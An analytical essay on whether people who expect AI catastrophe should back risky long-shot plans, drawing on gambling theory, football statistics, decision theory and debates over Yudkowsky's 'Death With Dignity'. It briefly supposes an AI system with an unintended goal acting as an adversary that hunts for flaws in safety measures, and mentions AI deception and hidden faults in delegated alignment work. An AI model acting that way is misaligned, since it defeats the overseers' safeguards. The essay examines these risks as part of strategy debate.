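Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved the best-known result about gambling to reach a target. Shepp (2009) retells a story from their book in which the mafia will kill you unless you repay all the money you owe. You have part of it, and the only way to get the rest is to gamble in a casino where the odds are against you. Dubins and Savage showed that no strategy beats bold play, which means staking everything you have or just enough to reach the target, whichever is less.

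Suppose you have $20, need $100, and can bet on red at an American roulette wheel, where 18 of the 38 pockets are red and a winning bet pays even money. You stake the $20. If you win, you stake all $40, and if you win again, you have $80. Now you stake only $20, because that is all you need. If you lose, you still have $60 and can stake $40 for another try. Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, derives formulas for bold play and for "timid play", in which the gambler makes the same small bet every time. They give these chances of reaching $100:

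| Bet | Chance of turning $20 into $100 |
|---|---|
| $1 every time | 0.02% |
| $2 every time | 1.0% |
| $5 every time | 7.3% |
| $10 every time | 12.6% |
| $20 every time | 16.0% |
| Bold play | 17.3% |

The casino keeps about 5.3 cents of every dollar staked, on average, so the gambler has the best chance of reaching the target by staking as little in total as possible along the way. A bold player makes about two bets and stakes about $51 in total. A one-dollar player makes about 380 bets, and the casino's 5.3% of that $380 is the player's entire $20. Good and bad luck nearly cancel out over so many small bets, leaving a steady loss. In a fair game, both players would have a 20% chance of reaching the target.

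Bold play is a mistake when the odds favour the gambler. If 20 of the 38 pockets were red, one-dollar bets on red would turn $20 into $100 about 88% of the time, compared with about 23% for bold play. Siegrist shows that this timid play is then optimal for a gambler who has to bet in whole dollars. The gambler is $80 short in both casinos, so being far behind doesn't by itself justify bold play. The choice depends on whether patient play gains or loses ground.

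A shortage of time can also justify larger bets. In the favourable casino, the one-dollar player needs about 1,300 spins on average, so a gambler with only ten minutes before closing time must bet more. To justify a riskier plan, a pessimist about AI therefore has to claim either that ordinary research is losing ground or that it will not gain enough in time. Yudkowsky and Soares gave the second reason when they stopped focusing on alignment research.

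The boldest option is sometimes not the best, even in unfavourable games. If the target is $100 and the casino caps bets at $25, betting as boldly as the cap allows is still optimal. With a cap of $30 it need not be, according to *Subfair red-and-black with a limit*. Zhang (2009) describes a loan shark who increases the debt every time the gambler places a bet. Chen, Shepp and Zame found that bold play can stop being optimal in this case, even though the growing debt seems to make speed more important. So the theorem gives limited guidance outside the game that Dubins and Savage studied, and even less in AI safety, where nobody knows the odds or the size of the shortfall.

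### Down by thirty points

Soon after Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity", a LessWrong user published a post about an American football team that trails by 30 points with eight minutes left and needs at least four touchdowns. Short passes and running plays would gain a few yards at a time and might produce one touchdown, or two with luck. He recommends long passes instead, even if 95% of them fail, and perhaps some trick plays. He warns that this will feel wrong, because the defence will happily concede an easy ten yards and each gain will feel like progress, even though there is too little time to win that way.

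He also suggests that coaches don't play this way because one who orders a string of long passes and loses by 30 looks foolish, while one who moves steadily up the field and loses by 14 appears to have kept the team fighting. He explained in the comments that he had AI alignment in mind. He wrote that if the world will end in about ten years, winning matters far more than other considerations, and people need to throw some long passes.

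On this view, much respectable alignment research resembles the easy ten yards. It produces publishable results and a sense of progress but won't achieve enough before the deadline. The argument for counting progress in log odds supports the opposite conclusion, because a small improvement can be valuable if other people build on it. The right view depends on how much time is left and how well the pieces fit together. A football coach can read the score and the clock, but an alignment researcher has to guess at both, and a wrong guess could lead a winning side to adopt a losing strategy. One commenter similarly said that the hard part is knowing when to take risks and how large they should be, and that this is even harder with AI.

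### Do people take too few risks?

Some evidence supports the claim about coaches. Romer (2005), in *Do Firms Maximize?*, studied a decision that American football teams face many times a season. A team has four attempts, called downs, to advance ten yards. If the first three fall short, it can "go for it" and try to cover the remaining distance, but if it fails, the opponents get the ball where the play ends. It can instead kick, either for three points or to send the opponents further back.

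Romer used records of 732 National Football League games from the 1998 to 2000 seasons. He estimated how many points having the ball was worth at each place on the field, counting both the points a team would score next and the value of the position that followed. He then used these values to compare kicking with going for it on fourth down. Because teams rarely went for it, he estimated their chances from third-down plays. He used only the first quarter, when the score and the clock have little effect on strategy.

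Teams went for it on only 9 of the 1,604 fourth downs where kicking was better, but they kicked on 959 of the 1,068 where going for it was better. The clearest example is a fourth down two yards from the goal. A kick is almost certain to bring three points, and a run or pass has about a three-in-seven chance of bringing seven, so the two choices are worth about the same in immediate points. But a failed run or pass leaves the opponents starting near their own goal. Romer estimates that going for it raises the chance of winning by about three percentage points. The team kicked all nine times this situation arose in his sample.

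Going for it was better on average as well as riskier, so this result does not show that teams should have sacrificed expected points for variance. The evidence about losing teams is closer to the argument for long shots. Romer looked at 3,065 later fourth downs on which the team with the ball was behind but still had a realistic chance of winning. His first-quarter estimates, which place no value on risk itself, favoured going for it 1,147 times. The teams did so only 596 times, although being behind should have made them go for it more often than those estimates favoured.

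Romer points out that ordinary risk aversion can't explain this caution. A game has a winner and a loser, so even a coach who hates losing far more than he enjoys winning should choose whatever makes winning most likely. Romer offers two other explanations. Coaches, owners or fans may dislike seeing the chance of victory fall after a failed gamble, though to explain some of the choices, they would have to weigh such a fall about three times as heavily as an equal rise. Or coaches may want to maximise the chance of winning but trust instincts that are too cautious.

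A later study of fourth downs, *What was lost?*, notes that Romer did not account for the teams' ability. However, when he repeated part of his analysis without the third of games expected to be most one-sided, the value of each field position barely changed. The mistakes also had a fairly small effect on a team's chance of winning. Romer estimates that better fourth-down decisions over a whole game would have raised it by 2.1 percentage points, or slightly more than one extra win every three seasons.

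Professional coaches earned about $3 million a year, faced the same choice repeatedly, and could see how other coaches' choices turned out. If they were still too cautious, researchers and funders may be too, especially if colleagues would blame them for a strange project that failed. But Romer could show that coaches were too cautious only because he had data on thousands of similar plays. No such record exists for unorthodox alignment plans, so his study is a reason to check for excessive caution, but it doesn't show that any particular plan deserves more support.

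### When the reasoning fails

The underdog's argument works only if falling just short is as bad as falling far short. This is true of a debtor whom the mafia will kill for being a dollar short, but it may not be true of AI. If a nearly aligned superintelligence would leave people alive but powerless, most people would prefer that to extinction, and a plan that made complete success slightly more likely but replaced many near misses with extinction might be a bad choice.

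Being far behind justifies a riskier plan only if there is also a limit on how much can be lost. In a forum exchange about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster), one commenter suggested that people who disagree about strategy may disagree about whether the world is above or below the threshold for survival. Those who think it is below should want more variance, and those who think it is above should want less. Another commenter replied that lowering the risk is good at any level. He proposed a model where cutting the risk from 32% to 16% is as hard as cutting it from 16% to 8%, and an attempt to halve the risk might accidentally double it.

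If the risk is 32%, such an attempt either lowers it by 16 points or raises it by 32, so it is worthwhile only if it works more than two times in three. If the risk is 90%, success lowers it by 45 points, but failure can raise it by only 10, because the risk cannot exceed 100%. The attempt is then worthwhile if it works more than about 18% of the time. At 99%, a 2% chance of working is enough. As in the gain formula, a plan's harms count for less when the risk is already high.

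The person who gambles may have a limit on their own losses that other people do not have. Downs and Rocke (1994) analysed this problem in war in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*. Citizens usually know less than their leader about whether a war is wise, so they have to judge the leader by how it turns out. The threat of removal discourages reckless wars. But a leader who is already losing and will be removed if the fighting stops may keep fighting in the hope of a lucky victory, even though well-informed citizens would end the war. Political scientists call this "gambling for resurrection".

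Suppose that continuing a war offers a 10% chance of victory and will certainly kill another 20,000 people. A leader who cares only about staying in office compares a 10% chance of keeping it with no chance if he stops, while the citizens also have to weigh the deaths. Writers on the subject often cite the 1982 invasion of the Falkland Islands, which Argentina's military ruler, Leopoldo Galtieri, ordered while facing trouble at home. Britain won, and Galtieri lost power the same year. In such cases, though, one can seldom prove that a leader acted to save his own position.

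An AI company close to bankruptcy, or a research group about to lose its funding, could face a similar temptation. A pessimist who expects everyone to die soon need not be selfish in this way, since they believe nobody else has much to lose either. But that is true only if the pessimist is right about what will happen without the riskier plan.

Another reason to hold back is that there may be a later round. The football post acknowledges that a team 30 points down in an ordinary midweek game might do better to save its strength for the next one. A commenter said he would replace his best players to protect them from injury, because a comeback from so far behind might have a one-in-a-million chance. But in a play-off, he would keep trying to win.

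A superintelligence that takes over might leave no further chances to act, but there may be several before then. Suppose a drastic plan has a 3% chance of working if people try it now. If they wait, there is a 10% chance that governments become willing to try something better, which would have a 50% chance of working. Waiting therefore gives a 5% chance of success. If trying the drastic plan now would discredit its supporters and make governments unwilling to listen, waiting is better. If a failed attempt would leave the later opportunity intact, trying both is better, with a total chance of success of nearly 8%. Similarly, in bold play, the gambler with $80 stakes only $20 and keeps $60 for another try.

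Finally, the riskier option must have a better chance of a very good result. A larger standard deviation guaranteed this in the bell-curve example, but a real option can have a larger standard deviation just because its bad outcomes are worse. For example, an option that leaves a side one unit short half the time and nine units short the rest has a standard deviation of 4 and no chance of success. Even a desperate side would do better with a steadier option that averages two units short with a standard deviation of 1.

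People can easily mistake uncertainty about a plan for a good chance of an exceptional outcome, particularly if the plan is hard to verify. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that a plan cannot work and a 10% chance that it has a 5% chance of working. Its overall chance of working is 0.5%, and the wide range of estimates does not raise that. A conventional project with a reliable 2% chance is four times as likely to succeed.

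### Is this just a taste for risk?

A person can accept everything above and still dislike risk. If survival and extinction are the only possible results, a cautious person and a reckless one should both choose the plan with the highest overall chance of survival. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk, which allows people to give extra weight to bad outcomes, agrees. With two outcomes, it values a plan at

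value of the bad outcome + R(p) × (value of the good outcome − value of the bad outcome)

where p is the chance of the good outcome and R is a function that expresses the person's attitude to risk. A cautious person's R makes a 50% chance count for less than half. But R always rises as p rises, so whatever someone's attitude, a higher chance of survival is better.

Attitudes to risk can change how options rank when there are more than two outcomes. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew used Buchak's theory to reach an alarming conclusion about longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are to ensure that humanity has a long future and that the future goes well. He imagined a choice between a Happy Future Fund, which makes extinction slightly less likely, and a Quiet End Foundation, which makes a painless extinction slightly more likely. He supposed that, without either, there is a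 1% chance of extinction within a century, a 1 in 100,000 chance of a billion years of extraordinary happiness, and a 1 in 10 million chance of a billion years of equally intense misery. Most of the remaining probability is on a mediocre future.

Preventing extinction raises the chances of the very happy future and the very miserable future by the same proportion. Under ordinary expected value, the happy future gets a hundred times the weight because it is a hundred times as likely, so the Happy Future Fund is better. Pettigrew then considers a moderately cautious person, who would rather be sure of seeing 35 new species of bird than have an even chance of seeing 100 or none. For this person, the happy future counts as if its chance were about 1 in 32 million, and the miserable one as if its chance were about 1 in 7 million. The misery therefore outweighs the happiness by almost five to one,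 so the Quiet End Foundation is better.

Pettigrew argues that even people who don't mind risk may have to accept this conclusion when they choose on behalf of others. In his example, the leader of eight roped climbers must decide whether to attempt a dangerous stretch before she can consult the group. If she falls, they all fall. Five would want to go on and three would want to turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because a choice that could seriously harm people should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. He suggests that anyone choosing for humanity should also be fairly cautious, since most people dislike risk. He says he has made the conclusion plausible but has not proved it.

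One critic argued for rejecting Buchak's theory because ordinary people would think it insane to destroy the world to avoid a 1 in 10 million risk of a terrible future. Pettigrew answered that expected value also leads to strange conclusions about tiny chances of enormous benefits. When the critic asked how much depends on the assumed chance of misery, Pettigrew agreed that it matters. With his other numbers unchanged, lowering that chance from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million would make the Happy Future Fund the better choice again for the moderately cautious person.

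If Pettigrew is right, someone who dislikes risk could support one long shot and oppose another with the same chance of success. They could support a plan that would leave the world no worse off if it failed, since only the chance of survival is at stake. They might refuse a plan that could also produce a future worse than extinction, even if it had the highest expected value.

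## Is "otherwise we are lost anyway" a good reason?

People who back a long shot because nothing else seems likely to work sometimes plan as if it will succeed. They reason that only the futures where it works matter, because everyone dies in the others whatever anyone does. Yudkowsky rejected this reasoning on 1 April 2022 in "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", which also proposed measuring progress in log odds.

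### How serious the post was

Yudkowsky wrote that MIRI had not solved alignment, that nobody else was about to, and that humanity would almost certainly not survive. Because people find it hard to work for a goal they expect to miss, he suggested they aim to help humanity "die with dignity" instead. He defined dignity as humanity's log odds of survival, so people still earn it by making survival more likely.

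The date left many readers unsure how much of this he meant. A colleague at MIRI then clarified, with Yudkowsky's and Soares's endorsement, that the title was a joke, since expecting doom is not a strategy. The answer to the last question was also a joke. In it, Yudkowsky tells an anxious reader that the post is an April Fool's joke, or a preview of what he might need to say if things became that desperate. He meant the rest, although "0%" was a loose way of saying "very low".

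The colleague added that MIRI had not given up and did not require its staff to share Yudkowsky's outlook. In a survey a year earlier, the five MIRI researchers who replied had put the chance of a bad outcome at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Three of the five therefore gave humanity at least a 30% chance of avoiding one, and at those odds it is untrue that we are otherwise lost.

In the post's second question, an imaginary reader has a clever scheme for saving the world. The reader asks whether to act as if it will work, despite strong arguments that it won't, because if those arguments are right everyone is dead anyway. When Yudkowsky says no, the reader appeals to expected utility, arguing that all the value humanity can hope for lies in the worlds where the scheme is feasible.

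### The mistake in the reasoning

The reader is right that futures in which a choice makes no difference can't affect which option is best. Someone deciding whether to run for a bus can ignore the possibility that it has already left. But the reader also assumes, mistakenly, that nothing else could help in the futures where the scheme fails.

Suppose the scheme has a 1% chance of being feasible. A group can put all its effort into the scheme, or split its effort equally between the scheme and more generally useful work.

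| How the group spends its effort | Survival if the scheme is feasible | Survival if it is not | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on the scheme | 50% | 0% | 0.50% |
| Half on the scheme, half on general work | 40% | 1% | 1.39% |

Dividing the effort nearly triples the overall chance. A group that chooses to assume the scheme is feasible looks only at the first column of percentages, where concentrating on the scheme seems better. Concentrating on it would be correct only if the general work added less than about 0.1 percentage points in the other 99% of cases.

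Yudkowsky's first objection is to people who pursue an improbable scheme without multiplying its benefits by its real chance of being feasible. He says they have left the real world for an imaginary one that is easier to save. A person can still pursue an improbable scheme without making this mistake, as long as they take those odds into account.

### Betting on one piece of luck

Yudkowsky called his next reply the most fundamental. He thinks that if humanity survives, it will be because people kept a realistic view of their situation until something turned out to be easier than expected, and were then able to use it. People who have committed to one scheme can benefit only from the luck that their scheme needs.

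His colleague gave examples of how to prepare for an unknown kind of lucky break. One was to build teams that are very good at running machine-learning experiments, so they are ready if someone finds a promising method. Another was to work out in advance what evidence would show that a lucky break had happened.

Some of this is logic, because a lucky break of any kind is at least as likely as one specific lucky break. But Yudkowsky's description of how survival would happen is an empirical claim, and he has no data for it because nobody has watched a civilisation get through this problem.

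The logic doesn't settle the matter, because general preparation may help only slightly with any particular lucky break. If such a break has a 5% chance of happening, and preparation determines whether we can use it one time in ten, then preparation adds 0.5 percentage points to the chance of survival. A scheme that has a 1% chance of getting the luck it needs, and would then work 60% of the time, adds 0.6 points. If preparation made the difference one time in eight, it would add 0.625 points, slightly more than the scheme.

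### How assumptions pile up

Yudkowsky also says that people who make one convenient assumption go on to make more. Each time they meet an unpleasant possibility, they tell themselves that they are doomed if it is true, so they may as well assume it is false. Six independent assumptions that each have a 50% chance of being true have only a 1 in 64 chance of all being true, even if none of them seemed far-fetched when it was made.

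The 1.6% depends on the assumptions being independent, and they often aren't. If AI systems are honest by nature, for example, tests of their behaviour will be more reliable and their help with research more trustworthy. Other assumptions make each other less likely. Slow AI progress would give researchers more time, but it would also leave them with weaker AI assistants.

Suppose the world is equally likely to be an easy one, where each assumption has an 80% chance of being true, or a hard one, where each has a 20% chance. Each assumption still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all six are true is now about 13%.

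| How the six assumptions are related | Chance that all six are true |
|---|---|
| All true or all false together | 50% |
| Each 90% likely in an easy world, 10% in a hard one | 27% |
| Each 80% likely in an easy world, 20% in a hard one | 13% |
| Independent | 1.6% |
| Three opposed pairs, each pair true together 10% of the time | 0.1% |

Someone who multiplies the six chances without considering how they are related could therefore be too pessimistic by a factor of about 30 or too optimistic by a factor of about 16.

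The arithmetic is sound, but Yudkowsky's claim that people keep adding assumptions and lose count rests on his own experience of them. He also says that if expected utility ever justified risking everything on an improbable assumption, a person could make exactly one such assumption in their life. The arithmetic supports keeping a written list of assumptions but not that limit, since one assumption with a 1.6% chance is no better than six independent ones at 50% each. His colleague suggested a gentler rule that a plan should not need several miracles, and that if it needs one, it should be an unusually likely one. He also considered it a warning sign when people adopt assumptions they would not bet on.

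### Why the most promising plan disappoints

Yudkowsky next claims that in a field like alignment, schemes that look as if they might work almost never do. He compares alignment to building rocket prototypes and computer security, where things go wrong in ways nobody foresaw, and expects alignment to be worse. If a scheme seemed certain to work even to him, he would give it perhaps a 50% chance in practice, and he would give no chance to one that seemed 40% likely to work.

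These figures fit together better as odds than as probabilities, because halving a 40% probability gives 20%, not Yudkowsky's zero. If "certain" means 99%, then lowering it to 50% divides the odds by 99. Dividing the odds of a 40% scheme by 99 leaves a chance of about 0.7%, which is close to zero. But he gives no evidence for a reduction that large.

The view that promising schemes tend to disappoint has better support. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that when people estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate, that option turns out worse than estimated on average, even if each estimate was as likely to be too low as too high. This happens because the option with the highest estimate is likely to be one whose value was overestimated.

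The effect is strongest when the options are equally good, because then error alone determines which one looks best. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives the average overestimate as 0.85 standard deviations of the error for 3 options and about 2 for 30. For 10 options, it is about 1.5.

Errors in estimating a plan's chance of success can make a poor plan look much better than it is. If every unorthodox plan has a 0.1% chance of working, and people's estimates are typically wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, some plans will appear to have a 1% chance.

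| Number of equally good plans | Average overestimate of the best-looking plan, in standard deviations | Its typical apparent chance of working |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.5% |
| 30 | 2.04 | 11% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 32% |

If people have proposed a hundred such plans, the best-looking one will typically seem to have about a one in three chance of working, even though it is no better than the rest. So Yudkowsky may be right that an apparent 40% chance can mean almost nothing, if errors are this large and there are many plans to choose from.

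The problem is smaller when the options differ in true value. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a *Correction* to their paper, give figures for three options. If each is better than the next by one standard deviation of the error, the average overestimate falls to 0.54, and people pick the best option 73% of the time. If the gaps are three standard deviations, the overestimate falls to 0.07, and they pick the best option 98% of the time.

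Smith and Winkler correct for the curse by combining each estimate with a prior, meaning what one would have expected before making the estimate. If both the true values and the errors follow bell curves, the correction is

corrected estimate = prior average + w × (estimate − prior average)

where w is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors. The less reliable the estimates are, the smaller w is, and the more the correction pulls them back towards the average.

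For plans, it makes sense to apply this to powers of ten. Suppose a typical unorthodox plan has a 0.1% chance, real plans vary around that by a factor of about three (half a power of ten), and estimates are off by a factor of ten (one power). Then w is 0.25/(0.25 + 1), or 0.2. A plan with an estimated chance of 10% is two powers of ten above the typical plan, so its corrected value is 0.4 powers above, or 0.25%. The plan could be better or worse than this, and allowing for that gives an overall chance of about 0.4%. If careful checking reduced the typical error to a factor of two, the same 10% estimate would give an overall chance of about 3.5%.

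The correction lowers high estimates, but it can change which plan comes first only if some estimates are less reliable than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box was labeled with its exact contents, 50 coins. For each of the other nine labels, he took the true number and added the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, which could be negative. Those labels read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54.

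All nine boxes contained 45 coins each, including the one marked 60, which looked best. Even without opening them, a careful person could have guessed that they held similar numbers of coins, because the nine labels average 48.6 and vary about as much as the dice alone would make them vary. The best estimate for the box marked 60 is therefore about 49, so the box with exactly 50 is the better choice. In the same way, a strange plan with a high but unreliable estimate can be a worse choice than a conventional project.

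In the boxes example, the prior comes from the other labels. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, calls the general method hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which uses a whole group of options to improve the estimate for each one. There is no such group for plans to align a superintelligence, because nobody has seen one succeed or fail. If the typical plan has a 1% chance of success rather than 0.1%, the corrected figure in the earlier example rises from 0.4% to 2.7%. One commenter said it was unclear what prior to use, and suggested that trusting longer chains of reasoning less might achieve much of the same correction.

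The optimizer's curse is therefore a reason to heavily discount a plan's estimated chance of success, but not to reject every plan. Even a plan with a 0.4% chance of success can be worth pursuing if the chance without it is very low and the plan does little harm.

### Harm and wasted effort

Yudkowsky's last two replies are that such schemes usually do harm and that they take resources from better work. He blames the harm on the kind of people who invent the schemes, who answer every criticism by saying that everyone is doomed otherwise. His "usually" is an impression, since neither he nor anyone in the comments counted how many schemes had done harm.

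But his description of those people points to a real weakness in the argument. "We are doomed otherwise" supports every plan equally, so it can't help anyone tell a good plan from a bad one. It is a fair reply to the complaint that a plan will probably fail, but not to someone who has found a step that can't work or who knows a better use for the people who would work on it. It answers a warning about harm only to the extent that the chance of a good outcome without the plan is close to zero.

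In the comments, a reader suggested desperate measures to slow AI down. Yudkowsky asked how likely they were to work, and whether another three to six years would save the world. He said he was more cheerful about long shots that would not destroy the remaining hope if they failed.

The claim about wasted effort is true only of people who would otherwise do something more useful, and constant pessimism can waste effort too. A leading alignment researcher told Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI risk, that Yudkowsky's predictions that every plan would fail had hurt their motivation. Another reader said the post had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment. These are single reports, and they describe opposite effects.

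### Playing to your outs

In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish accepted Yudkowsky's grim estimate for the sake of argument and said he was recommending the same strategy, but he found talk of dying demotivating. He proposed that pessimists think instead in terms of "outs", an idea from the card game Magic: The Gathering. An out is an unlikely event, such as drawing a particular card, that would let a losing player win. A player who is far behind should stop trying to limit the damage, work out which outs remain, and play in the way that wins if one of them happens.

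This looks like the reasoning Yudkowsky rejects, because the player acts as if an unlikely card will come. But it is correct in the card game, because the player knows the deck. Suppose 40 cards remain, two of them would win the game, and every other draw loses whatever the player does. The player then has a 5% chance of winning by preparing for those two cards and no chance otherwise.

Several commenters pointed out that nobody knows the full set of possibilities in AI safety. One wrote that people never know all the ways they could still succeed, and that a terrible plan can look rational to someone who assumes there is no other way. People can make this assumption without realizing it, just by forgetting to ask what others might think of.

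Another commenter observed that one of the outs may be that the next few turns go less badly than expected. Suppose the card player's opponent has a 20% chance of holding a weak hand, and sound play would beat a weak hand half the time. Sound play then wins 10% of the time overall, twice as often as waiting for the two cards. Similarly, alignment may turn out to be easier than pessimists think, in which case ordinary research has a better chance than a desperate plan.

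Ladish anticipated part of this when he wrote that people can't just wait for a particular card and may need to spend most of their time looking for outs. They could search for new alignment strategies, exceptionally talented researchers, or policies that would give them more time. If they have no outs, they should keep looking instead of adopting the nearest thing to one and trying to make it work.

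His advice is also harder to follow in a group than in a card game, where one person plays the hand. A commenter imagined a hundred people playing to their outs without shared leadership, and expected them to work at cross-purposes. If ten groups each pursue a different scheme, and each scheme reduces every other's chance of success by a tenth, each keeps only 39% of its original chance.

Ladish replied to his critics that a shortage of good plans worried him more than a surplus of dangerous ones. One critic answered that doing huge damage on purpose is much easier than solving alignment, so a few people who took the advice the wrong way could do more harm than many who took it well could do good. Ladish called this a legitimate concern, but thought that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to carry them out badly. His example was Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve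 gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, but the attack still killed more than a dozen people.

### Telling a necessary step from a comfortable assumption

Ladish warns against relying on "comfortable improbabilities", but he makes an exception for things that must work for humanity to survive. He expects any successful plan to need several things to go right, and he thinks it is reasonable to start work on one of them even if the others will probably not happen in time.

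A person can work on one step of a plan that will probably fail without believing anything false. Suppose survival requires four independent steps, each with a 10% chance of success, so the overall chance is 0.01%. Raising the chance of one step to 20% doubles the overall chance to 0.02%. Someone who assumes that the other three steps will succeed thinks the same work raises the chance of survival from 10% to 20%. They overestimate its value by a factor of a thousand, and may accept sacrifices and dangers that the real gain would not justify.

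In practice, few steps are necessary on every route to survival. A reliable way to detect deception by AI systems would matter a great deal if companies go on to build a superintelligence, but much less if governments permanently ban it. A way to enforce such a ban would matter only on the second route. It is therefore more useful to ask how much of the remaining chance of survival depends on a step:

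gain = chance of survival × share that depends on the step × proportional improvement in the step

Suppose the chance of survival is 2%, and 80% of that chance depends on a certain step. Making the step 10% more likely to succeed would add 0.16 percentage points. If a private scheme accounts for only 5% of the 2%, doubling its chance of success would add 0.1 points. Here the more widely needed step is slightly the better choice, but a large enough improvement to the scheme would make the scheme the better choice.

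People can also make their preferred work sound necessary by describing it broadly. Almost every technical plan needs someone to understand how AI systems reason, but perhaps only one needs a particular new piece of mathematics. Someone who loves that mathematics can call it "work on understanding AI systems".

A fairer test is how useful the work would be if the rest of the plan failed. If people with different plans could use the result, its value does not depend on one chain of assumptions. One commenter compared such work to tidying a program when nobody knows where the bugs are, which helps wherever they turn out to be. Ladish said in the comments that he knew of no outs at the time and was working on things that an out might require.

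The test is biased against self-contained plans. The first step of such a plan is useless outside it, even though the plan may be the only one that can work. Its author can't defend that step by its other uses, so the case for starting depends on the chance that every later step will work too.

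## How can a plan be judged if it cannot be tested in advance?

People usually have to estimate the chance that every later step of a plan will work by reading the argument for it and looking for mistakes. They can't just try the plan, because the trial that matters is the first one with a system that could overpower people.

Smaller trials can help. A system that misbehaves in 1% of cases has only about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without misbehaving, so 300 clean trials are good evidence that the rate is below 1%. But this holds only if the trials resemble the real situation, and trials on weaker systems may not.

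A long argument is hard to check even when each step looks fine. A reader who is 95% sure of each of twenty independent steps should be only 36% sure of the conclusion. Plans built on unusual ideas also have few competent readers, some of whom will be the author's colleagues. Readers can only look for the kinds of failure that somebody has already thought of.

Even a failed attempt may teach people little. In the comments on his 2024 post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth gives the example of a hundred workers building a product that works only if all of them do their part correctly. The company gets one launch, which fails. Even afterwards, the worker who made the backup yellow connector can't tell whether he did his job properly, because finding the faulty part would be a large and expensive project.

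### The argument over clever schemes

Commenters on posts about QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval) disagreed about how to treat such plans. QACI is a proposal to give a very capable AI system a goal defined entirely in mathematics. Its main author, Leake, is head of research at Orthogonal, a group that studies the mathematical foundations of goal-directed systems. The index of posts about the plan, *the qaci alignment plan table of contents*, covers the formal definition of the goal, how such a system would run over time, and the metaethics behind it, and few people could judge all three.

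One commenter agreed that almost all clever schemes are doomed, but argued that if researchers therefore don't ask whether and how each one fails, they are sure to miss any that would work. The commenter took a security mindset to mean looking for a plan's flaws rather than assuming it is hopeless.

Another commenter replied that looking for flaws is only ordinary paranoia, whereas someone with a security mindset wants a very good reason to believe there are none. In this commenter's view, the hard part of making an alignment plan is learning how to rule flaws out, and inventing more flawed schemes does little to help. Choosing between schemes will be easier once people know how to build robust systems. The commenter still respected Leake for brainstorming, and thought it might be better than rejecting every idea.

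Another objection was that clever schemes have too many moving parts, and that an intelligent adversary can exploit each assumption. Leake would have loved a plan with few moving parts but didn't expect to find one, and thought QACI fairly simple compared with other proposals.

The point about an adversary is the strongest of these objections. Suppose one input in a billion makes a program fail. If users enter a thousand random inputs a day, the program will run for about 2,700 years on average before it fails. An attacker who searches for the bad input might find it in an afternoon. In AI safety, the attacker could be the AI system itself, if it ends up with a goal its makers did not intend. A plan that gives the system the right goal from the start would remove this attacker, but safety would then depend entirely on getting the goal right the first time.

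### What a reviewer's approval is worth

Suppose, using invented rates, that 1% of proposed plans are sound, and reviewers pass 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones. Out of 1,000 plans, they would pass nine of the ten sound ones and 198 of the 990 unsound ones, so a plan that passes has only about a 4% chance of being sound.

A reviewer who rejected every plan unread would be right 99% of the time, compared with about 80% for careful reviewers, but would never find a plan that works. This supports the commenter who wanted people to examine each plan. However, the 4% figure supports the other side, because it shows that a few clever people finding nothing wrong with a plan is weak evidence that it works.

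The table shows what would make approval more informative.

| Reviewers | Chance that a plan they pass is sound |
|---|---|
| Pass 90% of sound plans and 20% of unsound ones | 4% |
| Pass every sound plan and 20% of unsound ones | 5% |
| Pass 90% of sound plans and 2% of unsound ones | 31% |
| Three independent reviewers, each as in the first row | 48% |
| The same three, if they all miss the same flaw in a tenth of unsound plans | 7% |

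Reviewers who never reject a sound plan are hardly more useful than those in the first row. Reviewers who catch more of the unsound plans are much more useful, and adding reviewers also helps a lot if they make different mistakes. In the last row, 99 of the unsound plans have a flaw that nobody in the field would recognise, so they pass no matter how many people read them. A plan's author would therefore learn more from a hostile expert in another discipline than from a third friendly colleague.

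Even a 4% chance can justify another few months of study. It would seldom justify carrying out a plan that could do serious harm.

### Is checking easier than inventing?

Whether reviewers can catch nearly all the unsound plans depends partly on how hard the plans are to check. Some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku, for example, takes a long time to solve, but anyone can easily check a finished grid (Wei, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*). Engineers need years to write the code for a website like Instagram, but a user can quickly tell whether the site works.

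Christiano thinks this pattern is common enough for people to benefit from delegating difficult work, including alignment research, to AI systems. Wentworth disagrees, and his best guess is that this disagreement accounts for most of the difference between their views of AI. He says that if he picked a random object in his house, such as a keyboard or a water bottle, and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find that it was bad in ways he had never noticed but would have paid to avoid. Because buyers don't notice these faults, manufacturers have no reason to fix them. He expects delegated alignment research to have hidden faults for the same reason. He thinks there is almost no chance that Christiano is basically right about checking, but a significant chance that delegating most alignment work to AI will succeed anyway.

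Several people said that Wentworth had misdescribed the disagreement. One said that Christiano does not think checking is easy in general, and that he is good at hiring because he knows how hard it is to tell whether someone does their job well. Another pointed out that the claim is only that checking is easier than inventing, so a refrigerator with hidden faults is a counterexample only if building a better one would have been easier for the buyer than finding the faults.

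In an earlier post, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth pointed out that anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can tell whether any given program will stop. Christiano replied that he could reject any program that did not obviously stop. He compared this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If the pile is too close to six inches to measure the difference, the customer can ask for a taller one.

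Another commenter gave the example of a number that is the product of two large primes, which is easy to make but very hard to recognise from the number alone. Checking it becomes easy if the person who made it also supplies the two primes. Similarly, reviewers can reasonably ask whoever proposes a plan for whatever would make it easy to check. But if Leake is right that no simple plan exists, reviewers who send back every plan that isn't obviously sound will end up with no plan.

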